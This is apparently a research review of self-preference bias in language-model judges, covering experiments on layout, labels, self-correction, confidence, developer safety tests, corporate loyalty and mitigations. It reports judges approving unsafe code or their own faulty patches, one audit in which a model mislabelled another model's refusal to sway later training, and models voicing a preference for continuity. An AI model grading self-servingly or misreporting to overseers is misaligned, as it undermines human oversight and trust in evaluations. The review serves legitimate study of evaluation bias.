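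When a model rated another model's patches, the AUROC stayed at 0.99 in both layouts. But the graph of this result compares GPT-5 rating its own patches with Claude Sonnet 4 rating GPT-5's, so both the judge and the authorship changed. A test in which the models rated one another's patches as well as their own gives better evidence. In that test, the previous-turn layout raised ratings over those in a fresh conversation, and the increase was largest when the judge had actually written the patch. A developer who tests a judge on a fixed set of patches by other authors could therefore miss most of the bias.

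The models also rated the risk of insecure code and of certain actions taken with software tools. They often gave lower risk ratings when the action appeared as their own, and in one setting they were five times as likely to approve unsafe code. Some ratings dropped from near the top of the scale to the bottom. Large increases were five to ten times rarer. Giving Claude Sonnet 4 more room to reason before rating had no consistent effect.

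Seven of the ten models rated essays they hadn't written as more harmful on average when the essays appeared as their own. The largest increase was 2.42 points, for Gemma 3 27B. However, the paper's text describes shifts towards leniency as more common.

### Whether labels and layout conflict

Khullar and colleagues also tested explicit labels in fresh conversations, telling the judge that an insecure patch was its own or another model's, or not mentioning an author. Each model's average ratings typically differed by no more than 0.5 points across these wordings, on a ten-point scale. They conclude that an explicit label doesn't reliably cause the bias. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* seems to contradict this, since labels alone shifted its judges' scores by 0.43 points.

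But a gap of 0.5 on a ten-point scale is 5% of the range, while the label effect was about 7% of the range for story constraints and only 2% for research proposals. The effect on proposals is thus well below the gap that Khullar and colleagues consider small. They compare that gap with the much larger shifts from changing the layout, while Chae and colleagues ask whether the effect differs from zero, so both descriptions can be true of an effect of the same size.

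The studies still differ somewhat on the story constraints. Eight of the ten judges in that experiment shifted by more than 5% of the range, which is 0.30 points on its scale from 1 to 7. The task may explain the difference, since judges may have more freedom in rating a story's originality than in deciding whether a patch is insecure.

Neither study varied both cues together, for example by placing a patch in the assistant's turn and stating that another model wrote it. Chae and colleagues list interface cues among the things they didn't test. If the label cancelled the effect of the layout, the layout would matter mainly because the model uses it to infer who wrote the patch.

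### Errors that a model corrects only in the user's message

Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, found a related failure when models continue a reply that already contains an error. In one version of the test, the user asks for 1 + 1 and adds that the answer is 3. In the other, the user only asks the question, and the model's own reply already gives the answer as 3. Tsui measures how often the model still reaches the right answer and defines the self-correction blind spot as:

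blind spot = 1 − (accuracy after an error in its own reply / accuracy after the same error in the user's message)

On the simplest questions, Claude Sonnet 4 recovered from 99.7% of the errors in the user's message but only 42.7% of those in its own reply. Its blind spot, the relative drop in recovery rate, was therefore 1 − 0.427/0.997 = 57%. Across three sets of questions, from trivial ones to multi-step mathematics, the blind spot averaged 64.5% for 14 open models that answered without a separate reasoning stage and 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.

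This doesn't mean that models miss 64.5% of their own errors, because Tsui inserted errors that the models hadn't made, most of which they could correct when a user made them. When Tsui moved mistakes that small models had made themselves into the user's message, the models corrected only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. The models may have been unable to correct the rest wherever those mistakes appeared, or they may have failed to notice them for some other reason.

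A model also has to reply when a user claims that 1 + 1 is 3, but it can stop after giving that answer itself. Tsui's results fit this explanation. Adding "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%, so the models often could correct themselves but didn't start.

Tsui traces the problem to training data. In five common collections of training examples for chat models, at least half of the examples contained no words such as "wait" or "however" that might introduce a correction. In two collections written by reasoning models, the median example had 30 such words in one and 170 in the other. Training Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 examples of reasoning with corrections reduced its blind spot by 76%, even on mathematics, although over 98% of the examples came from other subjects. Reasoning models had little or no blind spot.

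Tsui also looked for the effect inside two small models by comparing their activations when the same error appeared in the model's own reply and in a user's message. Shifting Llama-3.1-8B's activations towards the pattern for a user's message raised its accuracy after an error in its own reply from 1.9% to 25.8% on one set of mathematics problems. A random shift of the same size made no difference. The model therefore processes the error differently depending on whose turn contains it. Tsui doesn't claim that the pattern represents authorship, because changing the speaker also changed the error's position in the conversation.

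In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) asked models to review a wrong step in their own earlier reasoning. In some versions, they kept the request the same but also repeated the step word for word as a user's message, a tool's output or a stored memory. Models explicitly rejected the step more often when it was repeated this way, by 23 to 93 percentage points depending on the model and task. The increase was significant in 10 of 12 settings. GPT-4o, for instance, rejected the wrong step in 40% of mathematics problems without the copy and in 90% when the copy appeared as a user's message.

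Each setting had only 30 problems, and repeating a step also draws attention to it, so the comparison isn't perfectly matched. In a follow-up with one model, setting the repeated step apart with brackets or tags alone produced part of the gain, and naming an outside source added more. The models often reached the right final answer without mentioning the error. Chen and colleagues therefore suggest that the models can check the step but lack a separate claim to reject. A silent correction is a problem if someone else relies on the reasoning, but it isn't evidence that the model overrated its own work.

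*RiddleBench* (2025) reports that a reasoning model can show a large gap too. QwQ-32B identified flawed reasoning 44.1% of the time when another model had written it, but only 17.3% of the time when it had written the reasoning itself. However, the two sets of reasoning contained different errors, and QwQ would probably find its own mistakes harder to spot wherever they appeared, so the result doesn't contradict Tsui's finding for reasoning models.

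### Confidence after seeing an earlier answer

In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) measured how seeing its earlier choice affects a model's confidence. They asked Gemma 3 12B to choose between two options for a city's latitude. In a second turn, the model received advice, supposedly from another model with a stated accuracy, and gave a final answer. Its first answer was either still visible or replaced by "xx". Researchers can't hide a first answer from people in this way, because people can't forget it on request.

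Seeing its earlier answer raised the model's confidence in it by 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1. When the model received no advice and couldn't see its answer, its confidence in that answer stayed almost the same on average, as it should without new information. When the answer was visible, the model became overconfident by that standard and never changed its answer. Kumaran and colleagues call this a choice-supportive bias, after a similar tendency in people. Gemma 3 27B, GPT-4o and o1-preview also changed their answers less often when they could see them.

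The table shows how often Gemma 3 12B changed its answer in three versions of the experiment, averaged over the different kinds of advice.

| Version | First answer hidden | First answer visible |
|---|---|---|
| Real cities | 32.5% | 13.1% |
| Invented cities, with their latitudes listed in the prompt | 33.2% | 17.2% |
| Visible answer attributed to another model | 31.3% | 33.2% |

The second version tested whether the model simply gives more weight to information in the prompt than to what it learned in training. All the relevant facts were in the prompt, but the bias remained. In another test, the model had to say which of two numbers was even, and the researchers replaced its first answer with the wrong one. The model changed the wrong answer 74.5% of the time, compared with 8.8% when its real answer was visible, so it wasn't just copying the earlier answer. It also corrected an obvious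 error in its own turn fairly reliably once a user asked for a final answer, a request Tsui's models didn't get.

The last row of the table matters most for explaining the bias. The effect disappeared when Kumaran and colleagues told Gemma that the visible answer came from another model of similar size. They conclude that the model sticks to its first answer because the answer is its own. Double counting, in which the model treats its first answer as new evidence even though it came from the same knowledge, would not explain this result. If a model is 75% confident and counts an answer with 75% accuracy as new evidence, its confidence rises by 0.15, to 0.75² / (0.75² + 0.25²) = 0.90. Another model's answer really would be new evidence, so it should raise confidence at least as much.

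A model with this bias can still give too much weight to disagreement. If a model is 80% confident and an adviser with 70% accuracy disagrees, then by Bayes' rule its confidence should fall to (0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) = 0.63. When Gemma's first answer was hidden, its confidence fell on average 2.58 times as far as Bayes' rule prescribes. In this example, confidence would drop to about 0.36, and the model would change its answer. Even when the answer was visible, Gemma gave opposing advice about twice the proper weight, after correcting for the boost from seeing the answer.

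Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, tested whether models are more confident in an answer simply because it appears in the assistant's turn. They took multiple-choice questions and placed each of the four options, one at a time, in the user's message or the assistant's reply. Six open models then rated their confidence that the option was correct. Confidence was higher for options in the assistant's turn, by an average of 15.8 to 26.8 percentage points depending on how the models were asked for their confidence. The gap ranged from 1.5 points for Llama 3.1 70B under one method to 46.1 for Qwen3 30B under another.

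A model would have chosen only one of the four options itself, so the layout had an effect even when the text wasn't the model's own. Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users, would have the opposite effect, raising confidence in the user's answer. But the experiment doesn't establish whether models trust their own turn too much or the user's too little. Their confidence matched their accuracy better when the answer came from the user, which suggests the assistant's turn is the larger problem.

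### Bias over rounds of self-refinement

*Pride and Prejudice* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) is an early study of models repeatedly judging and revising their own drafts. (This is a different Xu team from the one that studied résumés.) Six models wrote answers to translation, mathematics and writing tasks, then criticised and revised them for up to ten rounds. The program kept a revision only if the model scored it higher than the previous version. The paper defines bias as the model's score for its own text minus an independent score.

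One person scored 50 Yoruba-to-English translations from the start and 50 from the end on a scale spanning 25 points. GPT-4's bias rose from 8.06 to 14.6 points, Gemini's from 9.62 to 17.6 and GPT-3.5's from 19.6 to 21.9. The translations did not measurably improve by the human scores, though they became more fluent by a separate automatic measure.

In one example, the source text describes mice that used to be diabetic and no longer are. GPT-4's translation described four rats without diabetes that had developed it. Both GPT-4 and the human annotator gave this translation −11 points. After two revisions, the translation called the rats "non-diabetic" but still said they had developed diabetes. The annotator again gave −11, while GPT-4 gave 0, a perfect score.

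This growth in bias can occur without favouritism, because keeping only revisions with higher scores also selects for drafts that the judge overrates. Suppose ten drafts are equally good, and a judge's scores vary randomly around the truth with a standard deviation of 4 points. The highest-scoring draft will be overrated by about 6 points on average, whoever wrote the drafts. Xu and colleagues found the same pattern when Llama 2 7B picked the best of several of its own translations without revising them. Its bias rose from 8.75 points with one candidate to 20.9 with 32.

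The models also saw only the latest draft or criticism at each step, rather than a long history of their own work. The study therefore can't show that a model becomes more biased toward its own work as a conversation grows. It does show that a biased or merely noisy judge does more damage when its scores determine which drafts are kept.

Part of the bias may also come from style. Xu and colleagues had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Gemini paraphrase another system's translations. GPT-4 and Gemini had underrated the originals, but all three models' bias rose after paraphrasing, mainly because the paraphrases were worse and the models judged them to be better. The bias rose even though the translations originally came from another system, which fits a preference for familiar wording.

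### Commitment, consistency or recognition

Commitment is the explanation closest to human psychology. People often value an option more after choosing it, and Kumaran and colleagues argue that something similar happens in models. But a standard language model has no private memory of making a choice. If its hidden reasoning has been deleted, the model is in the same internal state whether it has just written a reply or is reading that reply at the same place in the conversation. So any commitment must come from the text and its place in the conversation.

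A second explanation, which doesn't require self-preference, is that models continue a conversation in ways that fit what the assistant has already said. Tsui's counts suggest that most of the replies they learn from don't contradict themselves. This would explain why models leave inserted errors uncorrected and why they become more confident in any multiple-choice option placed in the assistant's turn. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) gives a mathematical version of this explanation, in which the blind spot depends on how an error spreads through the model's later processing.

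A model's tendency to be consistent with its earlier words can also work against its current answer. *Who Flips?* (2026) gave seven models arguments against their answers. The models changed their answers more often, by 7.1 percentage points on average, when told that they had produced the argument themselves earlier. They deferred somewhat more to words the prompt presented as their own, although a model committed to its choice should have resisted the argument. This also suggests that explicit labels can matter.

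This account does not easily explain why models in the study by Khullar and colleagues inflated scores for their own patches much more than for other models' patches in the same position. If fitting in with the assistant's earlier turns were enough, both sets of scores should have risen. The researchers infer that models recognise their own answers in some way. A model might accept an inserted letter as its own but not an inserted patch, because a single letter contains almost no clues to who wrote it, while a patch contains many. This would reconcile their results with those of Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, though nobody has tested it directly.

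Familiar wording could produce the same pattern even if the judge doesn't recognize its own work. Asvin G. and Lindsey found that an early chat version of OLMo was more certain about its own text than about others' only when the text appeared in the assistant's turn. Khullar and colleagues found that ratings were most inflated under the same conditions, when the judge had written the text and it appeared in the assistant's turn. A useful test would measure how predictable each patch is to the judge inside and outside the assistant's turn, ask the judge who wrote it, and compare how well predictability and the judge's answer predict the change in its rating.

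Some of the harm may be unrelated to authorship. *Cross-Context Review* (2026), which proposes reviewing work in a fresh session, points out that models lose track of material in long conversations and that an early draft can anchor later judgments. Kumaran's result with the other model's answer is evidence against simple anchoring, but those conversations were only two turns long. Khullar and colleagues didn't test long conversations either.

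## Whether the error is self-serving

When a coding agent approves its own faulty patch, the error is self-serving in the weak sense that the agent's patch gets through. That benefit is little evidence of what caused the error, because a judge that is merely confused by a hard question can make the same kind of error.

An error can also be self-serving because it depends on the judge attributing the work to itself. A judge makes this kind of error when it scores the same text higher under the label "yours" than under "another model's", whether or not it benefits from the higher score.

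In the strongest sense, an error is self-serving if the judge makes it because it advances an aim, such as getting its code past a reviewer or protecting its developer's reputation. Only this kind of error is motivated, and it should change with its consequences. A judge that inflates its own score in order to win should stop when winning brings no benefit, and should mark itself down when winning would harm it. Having an aim doesn't require feelings. A chess program aims at checkmate in that it changes its moves when the route to checkmate changes.

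Training can make it hard to say whether the error is self-serving. Suppose a developer rewards a model using the model's own scores, and the same training also shapes how it judges. Generous scoring could then spread because it earns reward, much as a trait spreads by natural selection. But the judge wouldn't be pursuing anything when it graded, and it would stay generous even where generosity no longer earned reward.

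### The same dispute about people

Psychologists have argued over a similar question since the 1970s. People tend to credit themselves for their successes and blame circumstances for their failures. One explanation is that they want to think well of themselves. In 1975, Dale Miller and Michael Ross proposed that ordinary information processing could produce much of this pattern, because people expect to succeed and more readily take credit for results they expected. They also thought there was good evidence only that people take credit for success, not that they deny blame for failure. A later review found both tendencies in most kinds of experiment and favored a motivational explanation.

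The argument from expectations also applies to judges. Suppose exactly one of two answers is right, and in 90% of such pairs it is the judge's own. Before the judge reads either answer, the odds are 9 to 1 in favour of its own. Suppose the text of the answers then favours the other one by 3 to 1. By Bayes' rule, the odds are still 3 to 1 in favour of the judge's own answer, so it should choose that answer, and it will be right 75% of the time. In the other 25% of cases it prefers its own wrong answer to a right one, which counts as unearned self-preference. A judge that aims only for accuracy can therefore show this bias if it can identify its own answer, or if it rates that answer as plausible for the same reasons that led it to write it.

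In *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, Kunda (1990) argued that motives affect people's conclusions, but through these same thought processes. People who want to be accurate rely on the beliefs and strategies that seem most appropriate, while people who want a particular conclusion rely on those most likely to produce it. Even then, they can't believe whatever they like, because they need a justification that seems reasonable.

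If Kunda's account applied to judges, a motivated judge would favour itself most where quality is a matter of taste. Consistent with this, author labels shifted scores for originality more than scores for coherence. But a judge with no motive to favour itself would show the same pattern if it expected its own work to be good, because expectations have the most influence when the evidence is weak.

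Philip Tetlock and Ariel Levi argued in 1982 that the experiments on people were inconclusive. Kunda explains that researchers could construct both a motivational and a purely cognitive account of any result. Anderson and Slusher (1986) followed Tetlock and Levi's suggestion to model the process precisely instead of trying to decide between the two accounts. In their two-stage model, a motive influences which knowledge a person applies to the situation, and that knowledge shapes the explanation the person chooses.

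The two-stage model gives reason for caution about raising the stakes for a language model. Telling the judge that "the losing model will be shut down" might give it a motive, but this also adds text for the judge to interpret, and it might respond as a character would in a story about a threatened machine.

Tetlock and Levi's pessimism applies only partly to language models. A single score from a judge still fits both kinds of explanation, but researchers can run experiments on a model that they can't run on a person. They can delete its record of having written an answer, give it a false identity, or repeat the same judgement hundreds of times with one word changed. They could also train a copy to have a known aim and see how its grading changes.

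Few psychologists doubted that people like to think well of themselves, so they argued about whether this wish distorted a given judgement. With language models, it is unclear whether the wish exists at all. Lehr and colleagues point out that self-love probably evolved in people because it helped them survive, and that models haven't faced similar competitive pressures.

### What each explanation predicts

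The table compares four explanations. One is that the judge responds to an identity cue whatever the consequences. An identity cue is anything that indicates to the judge that the work is its own.

| Test | Chance error | Familiarity | Identity cue | Aim | Tested? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind judging | No bias after accounting for difficulty | Favours predictable text, often its own | No bias unless the judge recognises its work | No bias unless the judge recognises its work | Yes, with mixed results |
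| False author labels | No effect | No effect | Scores follow the label | Scores follow the label if a high score helps | Yes; scores often follow the label |
| Relatives' work | Same as strangers' work | Favoured, usually less than its own | Favoured only if relatives count as "self" | Favoured as allies or marked down as rivals | Yes; judges often favour relatives |
| Wrong answers | Accepts others' errors as often as its own | Accepts its own more often if they are more predictable | Accepts its own more often if it recognises them | Accepts its own more often where that pays | Yes; judges accept many of others' errors too |
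| Raised stakes | No change, or fewer errors | No change | No change | Bias grows with the gain and reverses if a high score does harm | Not by the studies behind the other rows |

Existing experiments separate chance error from the other explanations well, and familiarity from identity cues reasonably well, but they are poor at detecting an aim. In the first four rows, the predictions for an aim either match those for identity cues or depend on what the aim is. An aim can therefore explain why a judge favours its relatives, if they are treated as allies, or why it marks them down, if they are treated as rivals. Tetlock and Levi complained about this flexibility, and only the last row limits it.

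### Developers' own tests

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a report on the model's safety tests, covers several kinds of self-serving bias. In the main test, Claude picks the best of several items, one of which the prompt marks as its own. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) defines the score as the percentage change in how often the model picks an item once the prompt ties that item to the model's identity. Of the four Claude models compared, Sonnet 4.5 was the least biased.

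Anthropic also had automated language-model investigators probe Sonnet 4.5, starting from 31 instructions about subtle biases. When fictional users asked whether to use Claude or another model, Sonnet 4.5 slightly favoured itself, even if the others had marginally better performance figures. In one conversation, the system prompt identified Sonnet 4.5 as Claude Sonnet 4, and invented figures showed a competitor beating the older Claude Sonnet 3.5. Sonnet 4.5 recommended the competitor but suggested that the user also consider newer Claude models, such as Claude Sonnet 4. That is sound advice if the newer model really is better, so the bias is hard to establish.

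Sonnet 4.5 sometimes described itself as valuing continuity and autonomy, but Anthropic found that it very consistently kept such preferences from influencing its actions when they weren't the topic of conversation. A model can therefore describe an aim without acting on it, and presumably can also act on an aim it doesn't describe, which matters when judging whether self-preference bias is motivated.

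Bloom is Anthropic's open-source tool for building tests of this kind automatically. A researcher describes a behaviour. A model then works out what would count as an example, invents scenarios and plays them out with the model under test. A judge scores each conversation from 1 to 10 for how strongly the behaviour appears, and the main result is the share that score 7 or more.

A typical scenario for self-preferential bias shows the model several abstracts for a research paper, all about equally good, one of them supposedly its own. Gupta and colleagues ran three sets of 100 such scenarios on each of 16 models. They define the bias as "knowingly" choosing options that favour oneself when acting as a neutral judge. The scenarios can show which option a model chose, but not whether it knew it was being partial.

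Bloom's judge could also count some random choices as bias, because a model that picks at random among four equally good abstracts will choose "its own" 25% of the time. The system card's measure avoids this problem by comparing choices with and without the tie to the model's identity.

In a closer study of four Claude models, Bloom ranked them in the same order as the system card. The evaluator was Claude Opus 4.1, one of the four models tested. Sonnet 4.5 was the least biased under nearly all settings, but the order of the other three changed considerably with how much reasoning the evaluator did. The evaluator's scores had a rank correlation of 0.86 with human scores on 40 conversations, but those conversations covered 12 behaviours, so few can have concerned self-preference.

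Letting Claude Sonnet 4 reason for longer reduced its bias, with the largest drop between medium and high effort. The bias fell because the model more often noticed the conflict of interest and declined to judge its own option, not because it spread its choices more evenly. A model trying to get its own option chosen would be unlikely to decline, so this counts somewhat against the bias reflecting such an aim. It also shows that the model can connect the label with a reason to be partial, which a simple preference for predictable wording wouldn't require.

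In the later test, Claude models graded transcripts labelled as Claude's or another model's. Anthropic ran it because it uses Claude to review the behaviour of new Claude models, and a Claude grader could be too lenient with them, intentionally or by accident. Some of the transcripts showed an agent giving itself extra permissions or misleading a user. Claude Sonnet 4.6 noticeably favoured transcripts labelled as Claude's in three of the four versions of the test.

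### How models describe their own makers

If an AI system has interests, they might include its developer's. According to *Section 4a*, an outside summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the little self-serving bias that remained in the model's general behaviour was a reluctance to disparage Anthropic, not loyalty to that particular model.

Finke and Casper (2026), in *Corporate Loyalty*, tested seven companies' models for this kind of partiality. They preregistered their hypotheses and methods, which limits the chance to pick a favourable analysis afterwards. They collected 206 negative news stories about the companies and had 21 models, three from each company, discuss them in response to 25 kinds of prompt. Some prompts asked for a summary, and others asked whether the story was a reason to boycott the company or replace its leaders. Judge models scored each reply from 1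 to 5 for how favourable it was in language, content and completeness, and the three scores were averaged.

A simple comparison would be unfair, because some companies have worse scandals than others and some models are kinder to everyone. In simplified form, Finke and Casper therefore measure:

partiality = (own models' scores on the company's stories − own models' scores on other stories) − (other models' scores on the company's stories − other models' scores on other stories)

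Suppose a company's models average 3.4 on stories about that company and 3.0 on the rest, while other companies' models average 3.1 and 3.0 on the same stories. The difference is 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 points. Finke and Casper divide by the range of the scale, here 4 points, which gives a partiality of 0.075. A value of 1 would mean the most favourable replies possible about the model's own maker and the least favourable about everyone else. They found:

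| Company | Partiality | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| xAI | 0.148 | 0.135 to 0.161 |
| DeepSeek | 0.082 | 0.065 to 0.099 |
| Anthropic | 0.047 | 0.031 to 0.064 |
| OpenAI | 0.036 | 0.023 to 0.048 |
| Alibaba | 0.004 | −0.015 to 0.022 |
| Meta | −0.003 | −0.017 to 0.012 |
| Google | −0.011 | −0.025 to 0.002 |

The xAI figure corresponds to roughly 0.6 points on the five-point scale and the OpenAI figure to about 0.14. Adjusting for whether a story broke after a model's training data ended made almost no difference.

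These models were writing about their makers, not grading their own work. But Finke and Casper also used models from all seven companies as judges and checked whether each judge scored replies differently when the story was about its own maker. No judge showed a significant difference. The xAI judge's estimate was 0.003, compared with 0.148 for xAI's models as writers.

Finke and Casper suggest that a partial judge would have had to guess which company's model wrote the reply, but their check compares judges by the company in the story, which the judge could see. It doesn't measure whether judges favour replies by related models. It is also unclear how a loyal judge would score the replies, because the score records how kindly a reply treats the company, and neither a high nor a low score would obviously help the judge's maker.

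Finke and Casper offer three explanations for the partiality, which could overlap. A developer might have trained or instructed its models to protect its reputation. It might have done so by accident, for instance by training on employees' writing. Or a model might have inferred on its own that its maker's good reputation is useful to it. They stress that they can't tell from their experiment which explanation is right.

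Only the last explanation gives the model an aim that it developed itself, and the results don't fit it especially well. If capable models independently learned that a good reputation protects them, Google's should have learned it too, yet the estimate for Gemini 3.1 Pro was zero. Under this explanation, the bias should also grow with ability. But at each of the four companies with a significant effect, the newest model was the least biased, although the margin was negligible at xAI and OpenAI. Finke and Casper caution that newer models may be better at recognizing when they are being tested.

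Giving a model a false identity could help separate these explanations. In Lehr and colleagues' word-association task, GPT-4o's score for preferring OpenAI to Google was 0.979 when it was told that it was ChatGPT and 0.100 when it was told that it was Gemini, where 0.5 is no preference. It even favoured an invented company when told that the company had made it. If a model's account of OpenAI's scandals also became more favourable when it was told that OpenAI had made it, a slant in its training data about OpenAI couldn't be the whole explanation.

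Other audits have reached different results. *Can frontier AI be impartial about itself?* (Hetzscholdt, 2026) presents an evidence review, written by ChatGPT, that describes two of them. In one, Rustom Dubash and Sorelle Friedler found that assistants ranked their own provider's models about 0.2 places higher than performance benchmarks predicted. In the other, Michael Conklin found no systematic self-interest in 26 measurements on legal, reputational and commercial questions.

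### Varying what the judge stands to gain

Lehr and colleagues vary who the model is told it is, Anthropic varies the supposed author, and Finke and Casper vary the company in the news. None directly varies what the judge gains from a favourable verdict.

The ratings of job candidates, security software and a medical chatbot in the study by Lehr and colleagues come closest to being self-serving. Hiring a candidate who had praised a model would do little for that model, but a good rating for software or a chatbot built on it could increase the model's use.

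If models favored themselves in order to be used more widely, assigned identity should matter most for the software and the chatbots. On a seven-point scale, changing the assigned identity shifted the gap between the two options by an average of 0.23 points for the candidates, 0.28 for the software and 0.41 for the chatbots, as calculated from the averages that Lehr and colleagues report.

The shift is larger for the chatbot than for the marketing manager, as we would expect if the model were trying to get the hospital to buy the chatbot, but there is a simpler explanation. A model that is told it is ChatGPT may rate ChatGPT highly. That opinion is directly relevant to a chatbot that runs on ChatGPT but barely relevant to a marketing manager who likes ChatGPT, so the shift would be larger for the chatbot even if the model weren't trying to influence the purchase.

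A proper test would hold the work and the label fixed and change only the consequences. Suppose a judge normally gives a text 0.4 points more under its own label. One version of the prompt would say that the lowest-scoring model will be withdrawn from service, and another would say that the highest-scoring model will be. If the bonus rose to 0.8 in the first version and became a penalty in the second, the judge would be responding to how the score affected it. If the bonus stayed at 0.4 in both, the label alone would explain it. Both versions mention withdrawal, so the added text itself would be less likely to explain a difference between them. Judges would also need to score other models' work under the same conditions, in case the threat made them more lenient towards everyone.

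### Weighing the case for an aim

The strongest evidence that a judge can misgrade on purpose comes from a simulated audit of Claude Mythos Preview, described in the review published by Hetzscholdt. Another model had plainly refused a request, but Mythos Preview recorded that it had complied. Its reasoning was that an honest label might influence later training and punish conduct that it thought was justifiable. If that reasoning reflects the real cause, the error was motivated, because the model chose the wrong label for its consequences. A judge that would mislabel another model's output for this reason might also mislabel its own. But this is a single episode, the model wasn't favouring its own work, and a model's stated reasons aren't always its real ones.

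In the news audit, Finke and Casper searched the Anthropic models' replies for signs of doubt that a story was real. The search flagged 22% of replies to stories about Anthropic and 9% of replies to other stories. This resembles motivated reasoning in people, who tend to question unwelcome evidence more closely, but the Anthropic stories might also be harder to believe. The gap would count as partiality only if it were larger than the gap for other companies' models on the same stories, which these two percentages don't show.

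Lehr and colleagues are also concerned that if a future model firmly associates itself with "good" and is later given goals to pursue, it may start out biased towards its own continued operation. This describes how an identity cue could become an aim, but it isn't evidence that one has.

The first reason to doubt that the error is self-serving is that a judge gains little from most of these errors. In a typical experiment, it scores a text, the conversation ends and nothing happens to the judge. Chance error and familiarity explain many of the mistakes without assuming the judge has an aim, since judges also accept other models' wrong answers and favour predictable text by other authors. Several judges underrate their own work. Models also fail to correct an error like 1 + 1 = 3 when it is inserted into their own replies, although it makes them look worse. And when an exam answer carried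 Claude's name, Claude scored it higher if it was in the prompt but lower if Claude opened it as a file, whereas a self-interested judge would probably favour its own name in both cases.

Weak self-preference in experiments does not prove that it is weak in use, because models may behave better when they detect a test. Gupta and colleagues found less self-preference in conversations where Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed more awareness of being evaluated. A defender of the motivational reading could use this to explain the weak effects. However, all ten judges in the story-constraint experiment gave higher scores under the label "your own selection" than under "another language model". The first label is about as clear a sign of a test as a prompt can give, so a judge that was hiding its partiality would have had good reason to ignore it.

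## What reduces the bias

### Another judge, or several

The simplest remedy is to have a different model grade the answers, which works whatever causes the bias. Taslim Mahbub and Shi Feng recommend this in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*. The replacement should come from another model family, since judges often favour models from their own family too. This is easy when checking one model's work but harder on a leaderboard, where the best judges are usually among the models being ranked. Wei-Lin Chen and colleagues advise choosing a judge that performs well on the task itself, because models that are good at a task are generally good at grading it, but that judge may be one of the models under review.

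*Replacing Judges with Juries* proposed in 2024 that several models vote, instead of relying on a single judge. Pombal and colleagues cite it as evidence that panels are more accurate and less prone to self-preference. They tested a panel of five judges from five families, in which an output met a criterion if at least three judges said it did. The table shows the ratio of false passes on the programming problems when each member judged its own code alone and when the panel judged that member's code. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference.

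| Member | Judging alone | Panel |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.15 | 4.18 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.78 | 1.29 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.34 | 0.48 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.03 | 0.41 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.83 | 0.95 |

The ratio fell clearly for four of the five models. On IFEval, the benchmark of checkable instructions, GPT-5's ratio fell from 1.47 to 1.10, but none of the changes there was large enough to rule out chance. Bugs from models that are weaker at programming are easier to spot, so the low figures for Llama and Gemma don't mean that the panel is biased against them.

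Majority voting reduces the effect of one judge's bias but doesn't eliminate it. Suppose five judges each wrongly pass 20% of faulty programs, independently of one another, except that one passes 60% of its own. The panel would pass 5.8% of faulty programs written by a model outside the panel and 11.9% of those written by the biased judge. The gap shrinks from 40 percentage points to 6, but the biased judge's faulty programs still pass about twice as often as an outside model's, compared with three times as often when it judges alone.

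Real judges also make some of the same mistakes, and a vote can't correct an error that most of them share. Pombal and colleagues looked at criteria that every model had failed, where "met" is always the wrong verdict, and found that the five judges still agreed more often than they would by chance, because they were passing the same failures.

It is less clear which panels work best. Pombal and colleagues write that the accuracy of the members matters most and that including different model families helps a little. But their regression, which covers 2,497 possible panels, predicts the average self-preference of the members judging alone, not the self-preference of the panel's vote. In that regression, higher member accuracy is associated with more self-preference. They also found that dropping criteria on which judges often disagree reduced the bias, though this probably removes the hardest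 criteria too. The main drawback of a panel is that it requires five verdicts instead of one.

### Hiding the author

Hiding the author takes almost no effort. The tester removes model names, filenames and phrases like "your earlier answer", then pastes the work into a user message in a new conversation. Khullar and colleagues found that models rated patches more accurately in a new conversation than in the one where they had written them. The reviewer lacks the task details from the original conversation, so the tester has to restate the requirements.

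Hiding the author removes only the bias that labels and layout add. Most of the experiments that found self-preference had already hidden the author, including those by Pombal's team and both Chen teams. If a judge's bias disappears when the author is hidden, an identity cue caused it; otherwise, the cause lies in the text or in the judge's ability to grade it.

Warning the judge about its bias seems to do even less. In *Breaking the Mirror*, Barzdukas, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) told Llama-3.1-8B that evaluators tend to prefer their own outputs, and instructed it to choose its own output only if that output was objectively better. The warning reversed none of the model's undeserved votes for itself.

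### Rewriting the answers

A judge might still respond to the wording of an anonymous answer, so Mahbub and Feng changed the wording. Their judges answered multiple-choice questions about long passages, gave a short reason for each choice, and then compared their own answers with other models'. Another model, Llama-3.3-70B, replaced two words in the judge's reason with synonyms.

When their own answer was wrong, the judges now chose the right one more often. These are the results for four judges that Mahbub and Feng added to their original five:

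| Judge | Chose the right answer, before | After | Recognised its own answer, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Small 24B | 26.8% | 33.5% | 8.3% | 7.1% |
| Kimi K2 | 28.8% | 32.2% | 67.0% | 65.9% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 28.3% | 31.4% | 76.2% | 72.9% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 60.6% | 63.9% | 46.2% | 42.8% |

Changing two words produced a gain of 3 to 7 points, but three of the four judges still chose their own wrong answer about two-thirds of the time.

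The edits don't appear to have reduced the bias by making the answers worse. Mahbub and Feng hired 30 annotators to compare 500 answers before and after editing, and the annotators saw no difference in quality. Judges also changed their preferences much less when the edited answer came from another model.

Mahbub and Feng conclude that the edits work by making the judge's text harder for it to recognise. I doubt that this fully explains the effect, because Mistral-Small gained the most but hardly recognised its own answers before the edits. The familiarity account fits this judge better, because a synonym that the judge wouldn't have used makes the text less predictable to it, whether or not it recognises the text as its own. The comparison is rough, however, because the recognition figures cover all of the judge's answers, not just the wrong ones.

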